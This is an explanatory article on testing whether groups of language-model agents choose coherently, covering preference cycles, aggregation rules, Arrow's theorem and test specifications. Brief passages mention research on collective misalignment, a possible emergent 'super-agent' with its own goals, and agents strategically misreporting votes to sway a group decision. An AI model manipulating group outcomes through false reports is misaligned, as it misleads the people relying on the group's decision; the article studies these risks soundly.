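# Testing whether a multi-agent AI system chooses like a single rational agent

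## What coherence tests are and why they are applied to groups of AI agents

A coherence test checks whether a set of choices could have come from one consistent ranking of the options. Economists and psychologists developed such tests for individual people, and since about 2023 researchers have run them on individual language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tests require only a record of the options offered and the choices made, so researchers can also run them on a group of AI agents (language models with instructions, a memory and often tools) that work on a question together and return one answer.

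Suppose a charity has money for one project and asks a system of five language-model agents whether to build a clinic, a well or a school. The agents exchange messages for a few rounds, and the system answers that the charity should build the clinic. The charity's staff will soon be saying that the system prefers clinics. But each agent has its own instructions and its own view of the conversation, and perhaps two of them favoured the school to the end. The system may have a stable order of priorities, or its answer may only reflect how that particular conversation went. One answer isn't enough to tell which, but a few dozen answers to related questions can partly settle it.

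A *collective* is a set of interacting AI agents, people or animals whose joint output counts as one choice. A *member* is one agent in the collective. The *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns the members' outputs into the collective's output.

Three arrangements are common. In a vote, each member gives an answer and a counting rule determines the winner. In a discussion until consensus, members take turns revising their answers until enough of them accept the same one. In a lead-agent system, one member assigns work to helpers, reads their results and writes the final answer alone. For example, the prompts in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) instruct such an agent to merge all the other agents' responses into a single conclusion. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) also describes hybrids in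 which a central agent plans while the others keep some local freedom.

The rule a group uses to reach a decision affects its accuracy a good deal. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) ran debates under seven rules, changing only the rule. Three agents, each with a different expert persona and all running on the same Llama 3 model from Meta, discussed questions with known answers. Under the voting rules they talked for three turns and then voted by naming one answer, ranking the answers, approving as many as they liked, or splitting up to 25 points among them. A tie led to another round. Under the consensus rules each agent stated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the debate ended once more than half, more than 66 percent, or all of them did. On MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, the smaller Llama model averaged 54.8 percent correct with voting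 and 28.4 percent with consensus. On MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge exam, consensus scored higher, with 36.0 percent to voting's 31.1. (The voting averages leave out approval voting, which often reached no decision.) A test of a collective therefore covers its members and its aggregation rule together, and a result for five agents that vote may not hold for the same five under a lead agent.

Testing the members one at a time would take less work, but it can miss what the group does. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) builds on evidence that safe single agents do not guarantee a safe group. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), in which three agents at a time discuss moral dilemmas, is motivated by the concern that a group may reach decisions that contradict the output of any single model and that safety checks on single models would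 miss. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) warn that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose goals differ from those of every member. If a group did have goals of its own, they ought to show in its pattern of choices, among other places.

### From choices to a ranking

If a shopper could afford either of two baskets of goods and took one, economists say the basket taken is *revealed preferred* to the other. Da Silva and Bonini (2026), in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, describe this as inferring preferences from observed choices instead of treating preferences or utility as directly given. This assumes less than the everyday notion of preference as a mental evaluation, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even the 1930s economists who wanted to remove pleasure from their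 theory kept. We can't assume that five language models in a loop make mental evaluations, but revealed preference doesn't require them to. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, similarly claim only that a single model behaves *as if* its choices came from some ordering.

In practice, the tester asks the system to choose between two options at a time. Chawla and colleagues used sets of 50 items, such as 50 jokes, and asked each of seven language models to choose between every two items in a set, which makes 1,225 pairs. They presented each pair in both orders and in four wordings, so that a habit of choosing whichever option came first would not be mistaken for a preference.

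Two conditions turn such a pile of choices into a ranking.

*Completeness* means that the chooser can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. When asked about the well and the school, the charity's five agents must return the well, the school or a tie. If they argue until time runs out and return nothing, their ranking is incomplete. In the experiments of Kaesberg and colleagues, approval voting produced no agreed answer in 59 percent of cases, often because the agents approved everything. A tester has to decide beforehand whether to score that result as incompleteness or as indifference. Many designs force a choice, so they assume completeness without testing it.

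*Transitivity* means that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose the five agents choose the clinic over the well and the well over the school. Transitivity then requires them to choose the clinic over the school. If they choose the school instead, their choices form a *preference cycle*, and no ranking from best to worst can reproduce all three choices.

When both conditions hold over a finite list, one can write the ranking as a *utility function*, which assigns numbers so that the better of two options always has the higher number. One way is to give each option the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. If the order is clinic, well, school, the clinic gets 3, the well 2 and the school 1. This works in general because, by transitivity, the clinic is at least as good as everything the well is at least as good as. The clinic's count also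 includes the clinic itself, which the well's count does not, so the clinic's number must be larger. A cycle rules out any such numbers, because the clinic's would have to exceed the well's, the well's the school's, and the school's the clinic's.

The numbers show only the order of preference, so a function that assigns 300, 2 and 1 describes the same chooser as one that assigns 3, 2 and 1. Measuring *how much* better the clinic is requires choices among gambles, and those choices must meet further conditions. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) test language models on four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity (roughly, however good or bad an outcome is, its probability can be traded against other things) and independence (mixing the same third prospect into both options doesn't change the preference between them).

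The construction has two limitations. First, it can fail when there are infinitely many options. Suppose a chooser always prefers the safer option and looks at cost only to break ties, with safety and cost both varying continuously. Its ranking is perfectly consistent, but Debreu showed that no standard utility function represents it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*. Second, the construction can succeed trivially. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a constant utility function, which assigns every option the same number, fits any behaviour and predicts nothing. A chooser that is indifferent between all options can pick any of them without contradicting itself. Good tests therefore include choices that indifference cannot explain, such as paying a fee to swap one option for another.

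### Four properties to test

A collective that chooses like one consistent agent should show four properties, and each has its own family of tests.

The core requirement is that a rational agent's choices contain no cycles. In the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a condition of this kind captures everything testable about utility maximization. The requirement matters for groups because, as Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century, majority voting can produce cycles even when every voter is consistent.

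The group's choice should also stay the same when only the description changes. If the agents pick the clinic when told that it would treat 600 of 1,000 patients, they should still pick it when told that it would leave 400 untreated.

Nobody should be able to exploit the system through a series of trades that it accepts one by one. If the five agents with the cycle above hold a grant for the school, they will pay one euro to exchange it for the well, another to exchange the well for the clinic, and a third to exchange the clinic for the school. They end up with the grant they started with and three euros less. Economists care about cycles because they allow this kind of loss.

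Finally, its preferences should be stable over time. If the agents decide in January to give June's donation to the clinic, and learn nothing new in between, they should still prefer the clinic in June.

These tests come from several fields. The idea of judging choices only by their consistency comes from consumer economics. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2010) traces it to Paul Samuelson's 1947 work, and Afriat later added an index of how far a set of choices falls short of consistency. Psychologists ran decades of experiments in which human judgment departs from the economists' model, including tests of whether wording changes people's choices. Researchers in animal behaviour applied the methods to monkeys, rats, pigeons and other animals.

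Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied such a test to a language model in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, which they call the first study of GPT's economic rationality. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices, and checked the 25 decisions against the generalized axiom of revealed preference, an exact consistency condition for budget choices. They repeated this 100 times in each of four domains, for 10,000 decisions in total: risky assets, money now or in a month, payments to oneself or a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. The model was more consistent than the 347 people in a parallel experiment. But its consistency dropped significantly when the prompt gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", even though the available options were the same. So a good score on one property is weak evidence of a good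 score on another.

GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, and Tak and colleagues find that models comply with the axioms more often when they write out their reasoning before answering. Cycles still occur, though. Chawla and colleagues found more inconsistency in all seven of their models than any single ranking plus random noise could explain. They suggest that one model may contain several internally consistent orderings and draw on one or another each time it answers, which they call the "parliament of thoughts". If they are right, a single model already resembles a group in some ways, and a group of five would be made up of five such groups. All of this evidence concerns single models, and nobody seems to have published a run of all four kinds of test on one group of AI agents.

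### Rational unity, accuracy and agreement

These tests bear on a condition that philosophers call *rational unity*. Rovane's *Group Agency and Individualism* (2014) holds that a deliberating agent committed to rationality aims at *all-things-considered judgments*, which are verdicts on what it would be best to do in light of everything it thinks. To reach them, the agent has to resolve conflicts among its beliefs and values, identify its options, and work out what its thoughts imply together. An agent has rational unity when its attitudes and choices fit together in this way, and Rovane had argued in *Rationality and persons* (2004) that achieving it is the single overarching demand that rationality makes on a person.

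Rovane thinks that a group can also achieve unity, by pooling its members' considerations and deliberating from all of them. She doubts that voting can achieve it, and gives the example of a philosophy department that votes on its doctoral requirements. Members who vote the same way on one requirement may have different reasons, so their votes on the next can differ. If students ask an official for the rationale, the official can report only that a majority was in favour. Philosophers disagree about whether a group that achieves unity is an agent in its own right. List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, are prominent defenders of the view that real group agents exist. Coherence tests address only a small part of these questions, because they record what the group chose and not its reasons.

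Coherence tests also don't measure whether the choices were good. Choi and colleagues stress that any consistent ordering is admissible and that the test requires no outside knowledge. One task that Chawla and colleagues set was to say which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. A collective that got every pair backwards would rank the isotopes with perfect consistency but score zero for accuracy. Because coherence doesn't depend on correctness, testers can measure it on questions that have no answer key, such as which project a charity should fund. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) builds on this by using consistency scores to evaluate models without labelled answers.

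Consistent choices may still be associated with better outcomes. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, households in a Dutch panel had 15 to 19 percent more wealth when the person who ran their finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, after controlling for income and household structure. This correlation among people may not carry over to software.

Agreement among the members is a third property, and the easiest to mistake for the other two. In the legal-reasoning experiments of *L-MAD* (2026), small models (around 8 billion parameters) that had to reach consensus often adopted the first or dominant line of argument even when it was badly flawed, and did better when they voted independently. Models of 30 billion parameters or more generally did better with consensus. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making*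 (2026) gives further reasons to discount agreement: groups of language models converge more strongly in simulated debates than groups of people do, and agents with an assigned political role drift back toward the model's default position. Agreement is also neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence. Five agents that agree on every pair will still cycle as a group if each of them cycles alone, and a group whose members never agree can have a consistent ranking, for instance when a lead agent with a consistent ranking ignores the rest.

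## Deciding what counts as the collective's choice

Whether a group of agents passes a coherence test can depend on which of their outputs the tester records as the group's choice. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) applied three scoring rules to the same 100 groups of people, who had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. The share of groups that ended in full agreement was 24 percent when each participant's last recorded selection was taken as final, 52 percent when only submitted answers counted, and 57 percent when only people who had posted a message counted. About a fifth of the participants had never posted, and one silent member with an old answer is enough to break unanimity.

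With AI agents, the tester must also decide which agents belong to the collective, which output counts as its choice, whether the agents remember earlier questions, and what stays the same from trial to trial. Each of these decisions can make the agents look more or less coherent than they are.

### Members, output, memory and conditions

Membership often changes while a system runs. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, describes systems that create or remove agents on demand, systems in which an agent leaves once it has given the same answer twice, and one in which "secretary" agents switch off members that do not align with the emerging consensus. Such changes can make a system's choices cyclic even if no agent changes its mind. Suppose two of three agents rank the clinic first, the well second and the school third, while the other ranks the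 school first, then the clinic, then the well. When all three vote, the majority ranking is clinic, well, school. But if one of the two agents that rank the clinic first drops out before the question "school or clinic?", the vote is tied. If the system breaks ties in favour of the option listed first, the school wins, and the system has chosen clinic over well, well over school and school over clinic. Switching off dissenters can have the opposite effect, making the system's choices consistent only because the conflicting agents have gone.

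The effect of discussion also depends on the mix of models. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), discussion among language models from three families reduced the group's error on four kinds of task, ranging from estimating numbers in images to forecasting sports results. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. A description of a collective is therefore incomplete if it gives the number of agents but not which models they are.

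It isn't always obvious what one member is, either. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out several candidates for the individual behind a chatbot: the model itself, a piece of hardware running it, the model as it runs in a single conversation, and the philosopher David Chalmers's "thread", which continues even when a service switches the conversation to another model. A tester has to decide whether such a switch replaces a member. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with legal liability, considers seventeen instances of Anthropic's model Claude and proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. That may suit liability, but it would spoil a coherence test, because a group chosen for its coherence is bound to pass.

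The tester must also choose which output to treat as the group's choice. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, the three agents write private reflections after their discussion, so each run yields a joint result and three private ones, which may differ. Suppose the charity's agents jointly announce the clinic while three of the five privately still favour the school. Either answer could reasonably count as the group's, but a tester who records the announcement on some questions and the private majority on others may create a cycle by switching between them. A lead agent's final message can also hide a deep split in the group by presenting one clear view.

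Letting the agents remember their earlier choices changes what the test measures. If the charity's agents can see that they chose the clinic over the well and the well over the school, they can work out that consistency requires choosing the clinic over the school, and answer accordingly. That is a real ability of the system, but it reveals little about whether the agents had a ranking beforehand, because their first answer, perhaps an accident, may determine the rest. If the tester clears the memory, the agents discuss each question afresh and any instability can appear. Clearing it is better for finding the ranking that the agents bring to each question, but a test meant to predict a deployed system that keeps its memory works better with memory left on.

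The remaining conditions to hold fixed include the model version, the wording, the order of the options, the order in which agents speak and the number of rounds. Chawla and colleagues repeated their analysis of single models within one wording and one order of presentation at a time, and the inconsistency remained, so changes in wording could not fully explain it. A model's name does not reliably identify what is running. Shao called a DeepSeek model under two names, one for chat and one for reasoning, and found that both led to the same build with different settings. However, when everything is held fixed, the result is established only for that one setting.

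### How consistent members make an inconsistent group

Even if the tester gets all of this right and every member has a consistent ranking, the group's choices can still cycle. In Condorcet's example, three agents rank three options as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a | b | c |
| Agent 2 | b | c | a |
| Agent 3 | c | a | b |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer a to b, so a beats b by two votes to one. Agents 1 and 2 prefer b to c, so b beats c. Agents 2 and 3 prefer c to a, so c beats a, which completes a cycle. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through the same case with margins, scoring +1 for each agent that prefers the first option of a pair and −1 for each that prefers the second. The average margin is 1/3 for a over b, for b over c, and for c over a. No agent made a mistake, and the cycle comes entirely from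 how the votes are combined. Chawla and colleagues report that Ramon Llull noticed the problem in church elections in the thirteenth century, long before Condorcet formalized it.

A tester who runs a knockout can miss this cycle. If the agents vote on a against b and then put the winner against c, they end with c. If they start with b against c, they end with a, and if they start with c against a, they end with b. Each knockout produces one clear winner, so the tester needs the full set of pairwise votes to see that the winner depends on the order of the questions.

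The same arithmetic applies to repeated trials. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) considers a population of consistent individuals whose pooled choices favour x over y two-thirds of the time and y over z two-thirds of the time, but x over z only one-third of the time. The same pattern can arise from repeated runs of one collective if each run follows one of Condorcet's three orders, so the pooled record cycles even though every run is consistent. Distinguishing such a mixture from a cycle within runs requires complete sets of comparisons from each run, as well as the statistical tests that separate cycles from noise. No user sees the pooled ranking either, since, as Chawla and colleagues point out, a user receives a single sampled response.

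Majority voting doesn't always cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites a theorem Amartya Sen proved in 1966, which gives a sufficient condition for majority preferences to be transitive. Roughly, the number of voters should be odd, and every three options must include one that all voters agree is not the best of the three, or not the worst, or not the middle one. If all the charity's agents agree that the well is not the worst of three options, their majority votes on those options cannot cycle, however much the agents differ otherwise. Condorcet's agents fail the condition because each option comes first for one agent, second for another and third for the remaining one.

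Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three options and at least two voters, no procedure for combining rankings meets all of the following conditions. Four of them come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, and an earlier edition of that entry also spells out the first.

- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
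- Unrestricted domain: the procedure can handle any coherent rankings that the members submit.
- Weak Pareto: if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single member's strict preferences always become the group's.

Independence is the condition that ranked voting rules usually break. With three options, the *Borda count* gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Suppose three of the charity's agents rank clinic, well, school, and the other two rank well, school, clinic. The clinic gets six points, the well seven and the school two, so the well wins. If the school is removed from the list, the clinic beats the well by three votes to two. The Borda count yields a ranking without cycles for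 any fixed list, but the charity's preference between clinic and well depends on whether the last-placed school is included.

Writers on AI groups disagree about how much the theorem matters. Tillmann takes it to imply that language-model groups have no optimal way to decide. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), who study firms in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, reply to such worries that Arrow ruled out a rule that is ideal in a particular sense, while they only want to describe the preferences that an actual rule produces. A coherence test is closer to their project. Even under Arrow's theorem, a given group may never submit a troublesome set of rankings on the questions it actually receives. The theorem also concerns only rankings. If agents' gains and losses can be compared, for instance to show that one agent gains more from a change than another loses, further rules become available,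 as *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains. It is hard to tell, though, whether a score of 7 from one language model means the same as a 7 from another.

### When the group contradicts itself across questions

A group can also contradict itself without any preference cycle. Suppose three AI reviewers have agreed to release a piece of software if and only if it passes its tests and poses no security risk.

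| | Tests pass | No security risk | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer follows the agreed rule, yet the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. It grew out of a puzzle about courts, where judges may vote separately on each element of a case and on the verdict. A tester can detect the contradiction only by recording the votes on the premises as well as the final recommendation, "don't ship". If the system instead votes on the premises and derives the recommendation from them, the same three opinions lead it to ship.

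*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends the problem from yes/no questions to questions with many possible answers. In its example, three experts estimate a country's GDP per worker, number of workers and GDP, and all agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
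| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

Each expert's first two estimates multiply to give their GDP estimate, but the medians are inconsistent, since 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion, which differs from the median GDP estimate. The averages are inconsistent too, because the average estimates of the first two variables imply a GDP of 3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

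Dietrich and List prove that the same problem extends beyond medians and averages. They set six conditions for a rule that combines individual judgments. The rule must accept any consistent individual judgments, always return consistent ones, treat members equally, and be neutral between any two sets of judgments when the group splits between them. It must also satisfy *issuewise independence*, which requires the group's judgment on each question to depend only on the members' judgments on that question, and *reinforcement monotonicity*, which requires the result to stay the same when one more member comes to agree with it. Their first theorem is that no rule meets all six conditions when a problem links three or more questions as the reviewers' problem does, with three answers that are inconsistent together although any two of them are compatible.

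Dietrich and List show that a rule accepting any consistent judgments can be proof against strategic misreporting only if it meets both of the last two conditions. These are the more debatable conditions, since it seems odd to ignore the members' views on productivity and employment when judging GDP, but dropping either one would allow manipulation. Averaging, for example, breaks reinforcement monotonicity. If three agents estimate a cost at 10, 10 and 16, the average is 12. The third agent can report 22 instead and pull the average to 14, nearer to its own view. The median stays at 10 whatever that agent reports above 10. Gaining this protection means giving up consistency. A further theorem shows that the conflict is general, since no rule that meets the first four conditions is immune to manipulation on linked questions.

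*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a benchmark for testing whether AI members would exploit such openings. A model receives preferences, a voting rule and a description of the election. A program works out the result of every ballot the model could cast, so that the model's actual ballot can be compared with the best one. Dietrich and List note that whether a person uses such an opportunity depends on how much they know about the others' judgments and whether they care about being truthful. If the agents misreport, a coherence test on the group measures their tactics along with their preferences.

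The median does better on accuracy. Suppose members judge independently and equally well, and each is more likely than not to avoid overestimating a value and more likely than not to avoid underestimating it. Then the median becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its probability of being exactly right approaches 1. Contradictions also become less likely, because the true values are consistent with each other. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, because members share evidence and talk to each other, and some situations mislead everyone. Under weaker assumptions, larger groups are still more reliable on questions where members *tend* to be competent, but their probability of being right generally stays below 1 however large they grow. The weaker assumptions are the relevant ones for AI groups, because five copies of one model share their training and will often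 be wrong together.

Dietrich and List conclude that the median performs reasonably well overall, and they discuss two ways to avoid its inconsistency. The first is to use the median only when the members can be ranked so that each one's estimates are at least as high as the previous member's on every question. The median answers are then those of the middle member, whose answers are consistent. The second is *premise-based* aggregation, which takes the median on a few basic questions and derives the other answers from those. This always gives consistent judgments, but they depend on which questions count as basic, which can be unclear for topics such as the economy or the climate.

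Premise-based aggregation also lets members manipulate the conclusion. Reviewer 2 thinks the software is unsafe, but under this rule the group ships it. If Reviewer 2 falsely reports that the tests fail, the group rejects the premise that they pass and holds the software back. The group's record would be consistent in both cases.

### What each aggregation rule allows

The five common rules differ in the kind of incoherence they permit and in how easily a tester can overlook it.

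| Rule | Incoherence it allows | How a test can miss or misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Cycles, and contradictory verdicts on linked questions | A knockout between options returns a winner and conceals the cycle |
| Unanimity | Gaps wherever members disagree | A default option fills the gaps and looks like a preference |
| Lead agent alone | Whatever incoherence the lead has | The test describes one member |
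| Score averaging | Reversals if members rescale their scores for a new list | One extreme scorer can outweigh a clear majority |
| Discussion to consensus | Any kind, since the result depends on how the conversation went | Agreement passes for stability |

A pure unanimity rule cannot produce a cycle of strict preferences. If every agent prefers a to b and every agent prefers b to c, then every consistent agent prefers a to c. When agents disagree, however, whether the group passes a consistency test can depend on how the tester scores the disagreement. Suppose one agent ranks three projects, from best to worst, as clinic, well, school, and another ranks them as school, clinic, well. They agree only that the clinic beats the well. If the tester scores their two disagreements as indifference, the group is indifferent between well and school and between school and clinic, but prefers the clinic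 to the well, which violates transitivity. If the tester scores them as missing answers, the group's ranking is incomplete but consistent.

Csaszar and Eklund show that a group that decides by unanimity can have well-defined preferences that differ from those of every member. They convert each member's utility for a project into a probability of approving it, combine the probabilities using the group's rule, and find the utility function that would make a single decision-maker approve with the combined probability. If two members each independently approve a project half the time, the group approves it a quarter of the time under unanimity. In the logistic form common in such models, approval half the time corresponds to a utility of 0 and approval a quarter of the time to −1.1, so two neutral members form a group that dislikes the project. In general, unanimity pulls the group's utility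 towards the lowest among its members, which makes the group more risk-averse, while a rule that lets any one member approve pulls it towards the highest.

Score averaging avoids cycles because the options can be ranked by their average scores. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) applies the idea to probabilities. After a debate, each agent states how likely it thinks each answer is, and the group's probability is the average. The result doesn't depend on how the agents are numbered. But because averages reflect the size of the scores as well as their order, one agent's strong preference can outweigh a majority. If four agents score the clinic 6 and the well 5, and one scores them 0 and 10, the totals are 24 and 30, so the well wins even though four of the five agents prefer the clinic. The group can also cycle again if agents change their scores for the clinic depending on which option it is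 compared with.

If a lead agent decides alone, the group passes every coherence test that the lead passes, whatever the other four agents say. Arrow's theorem permits this because the rule violates its condition against dictatorship. Changing what the other agents contribute shows whether a lead actually draws on them. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) ran such a comparison in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*. A lead agent answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, after reading either the other agents' ballots or random ballots that it took for theirs. With random ballots, the accuracy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, fell from 82.1 to 70.9 percent, and that of the open model Qwen-2-72B fell from 69.7 to 39.5 percent. These leads were clearly relying on the ballots, so their answers could shift with the advice from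 question to question. A lead that is consistent on its own therefore doesn't guarantee consistent decisions by the group.

When agents discuss until they reach consensus, no fixed formula connects their views to the result. Tillmann found that papers in the field sometimes differ on what "consensus" means, and that almost all of the systems also stop after a set number of rounds, whether or not the agents agree. Discussion may also contribute little to agreement. Shao gave language-model agents the starting answers of the people in the 100 groups and let them deliberate. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1 percent of the human groups reached full consensus, against 85.2 percent of the agent groups in chat mode and 95.6 percent in reasoning mode. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, consensus fell from 87 to 31 percent in chat mode, but only from 100 to 91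 percent in reasoning mode, so the reasoning-mode agents were mostly reaching the same answer separately. On a disguised version of the puzzle, 74 percent of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Results on questions of value look different. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, pooled 1,980 runs in which five language-model agents discussed topics from citizens' assemblies. Deliberation only slightly increased consistency between members, and it spread the agents' views further apart, whereas in human assemblies it brings views closer together. Shao's puzzle, unlike Flechtner's topics, has a correct answer, which may explain some of the contrast. A tester can't assume that discussion brings the group closer to having one ranking.

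Some designers prefer to borrow voting rules from elections. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 52 language-model systems and found that most either let one agent decide or took the option with the most first-choice votes (*plurality*). They object that plurality violates independence of irrelevant alternatives and can pass over an option that would beat every other option head to head. They proposed a module offering several ranked rules, including the Borda count, instant-runoff voting (which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices) and *ranked pairs*. Ranked pairs accepts pairwise results in order of support, along with whatever follows from them by transitivity, and skips any that conflict with those already accepted. In a cycle with unequal margins, it discards the weakest result. In Condorcet's case all three margins are equal, so the tie-break determines the ranking.

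With GPT-4 on MMLU, the six rules that counted votes or rankings were 81.9 to 82.5 percent accurate, against 75.6 percent for a randomly chosen agent's ballot. With most of the other models the gain was below one point. Having agents rate the options instead did worse than the random ballot for five of the eight models. These accuracy scores don't measure coherence. Ranked pairs always produces a ranking from a given set of ballots, but by Arrow's theorem the order of the other options must sometimes change when an option is added or removed. The ballots may also change from run to run.

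Another response is to accept that members will disagree and to specify how the group reaches a decision. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes a system in which four agents with different roles work through fixed stages under a limit on rounds, and a fallback rule decides if they don't converge. The output includes the chosen option, the remaining objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the question. Unlike a bare answer, this record lets a tester distinguish decisions the agents reached from those the fallback rule forced. However, the procedure used about 62 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single agent, and the single agent scored higher on overall quality.

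### The specification to write before the first trial

It helps to write down the scoring rule before seeing the results, because they can influence the choice. Shao preregistered an analysis whose main comparison was the test on all 100 groups. Shao added the two comparisons that allow for silent participants after seeing the data, discloses this in the paper, and reports all the comparisons. A tester who expects doubtful cases can name one main scoring rule in advance and list the alternatives to report beside it.

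For the charity's system, an invented specification might run as follows.

- The collective is five agents, all on one named model version with fixed settings, each with its own saved instructions and no tools. If an agent fails, leaves or moves to another model partway through, the tester discards that trial, reruns it and reports how often this happened.
- The group's choice is the majority of the five ballots cast after three rounds of discussion. The closing summary doesn't count.
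- On every pair, each agent must vote for one of the two options. A refusal counts as a missing answer and never as indifference. If missing ballots leave a tie, the tester records "no choice", and a second analysis treats those cases as indifference.
- The agents start each question with no memory of earlier ones. A separate set of trials, reported on its own, leaves the memory on.
- The wording and the agents' speaking order stay fixed. Every pair appears in both orders, and each run covers all the pairs, so that the tester can look for cycles within a run as well as in the pooled record.
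- The tester saves each agent's private ranking before and after discussion, along with its votes on any premises, which makes it possible to compare the group with its members alone and to see contradictions that the final answer hides.
- A change to the model version, the instructions, the number of agents or the voting rule makes a new collective, and its results go in a separate record.

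## Testing for preference cycles

The charity's specification defines what counts as one answer from its five agents, but not what to do when that answer changes between runs. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agents may choose the clinic over the well in one run and the reverse in the next. If a tester asks about each pair only once, an apparent cycle may be due to chance, and a real one may not appear. The tester therefore has to estimate how often the group chooses each option over each of the others, and compare those frequencies with an explicit model of a consistent chooser. The method comes from psychology and has been applied to people and single language models, but nobody seems to have published such a test on a group of AI agents.

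### From a list of options to a set of probabilities

The options should make a cycle possible. If one project is cheaper, safer and more useful than the rest, almost any chooser will rank it first and the test will reveal little. The psychologist Amos Tversky avoided this problem in 1969 by using five gambles in which the prize shrinks as the chance of winning grows, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The chance of winning differs by only 1 in 24 between neighbouring gambles. A chooser that overlooks this small difference will take the larger prize in each neighbouring pair, but may notice the larger difference between the first and last gambles and prefer the safer one, which completes a cycle. For the charity, a tester could list five projects in which expected benefit and risk of failure rise together.

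Five options make ten pairs, and showing each pair in both orders makes twenty questions. The tester repeats these questions many times and counts how often the group chooses each option in each pair.

The repeats must be independent of each other, which is hard to ensure with people. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students, who chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times. To keep the students from remembering earlier answers, the researchers rotated three sets of gambles and put an unrelated choice after every third question, so each student made 818 choices. With language models, the tester can clear the memory between questions but must leave the randomness on, because a system that always returns the same answer to the same prompt gives no new information when asked again.

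The number of language model calls grows quickly when testing a group. With the charity's procedure (five agents, three rounds of discussion, then a ballot), each answer takes 20 calls, so a hundred answers on each of ten pairs take 20,000.

A tempting shortcut is to count cycles and report the percentage. *LFQA-HP-1M*, a 2026 study of language models that judge which of two long answers is better, does this: *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7 percent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. Upadhyay, in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, finds violations of transitivity in 5 to 13 percent of cases when four open models recommend films. Such rates can rank models roughly, but it is hard to tell from them whether a model has unstable preferences or a stable ranking that it sometimes misapplies. (Coin flips would produce a cycle in a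 quarter of all triples.)

Regenwetter and colleagues show with a simple example that the number of cycles can mislead. Suppose a chooser prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If it prefers 0 to 2, its choices contain one cyclic triple. If it prefers 0 to 101, they contain a hundred. In both cases, reversing one choice would give a perfect ranking. The count was also misleading in their data, which contained 54 sets of choices, three per student. The two sets that departed significantly from their model of a consistent chooser contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples, while the others contained anywhere from 0 to 55.

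### Three models of a consistent chooser

P(a,b) is the probability that the group chooses a when offered a and b. If the tester always forces a choice, P(b,a) is 1 − P(a,b).

*Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if the group chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, then it chooses a over c at least half the time. When this holds for every three options, one can assign the options utilities so that, in every pair, the group chooses the one with higher utility at least half the time.

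*Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that when P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2, P(a,c) is at least as large as the larger of the two. Since a and c are further apart on the utility scale than either is from b, the group should find the choice between them easiest. Any chooser with one fixed set of utilities and the same kind of random error on every option will meet this condition.

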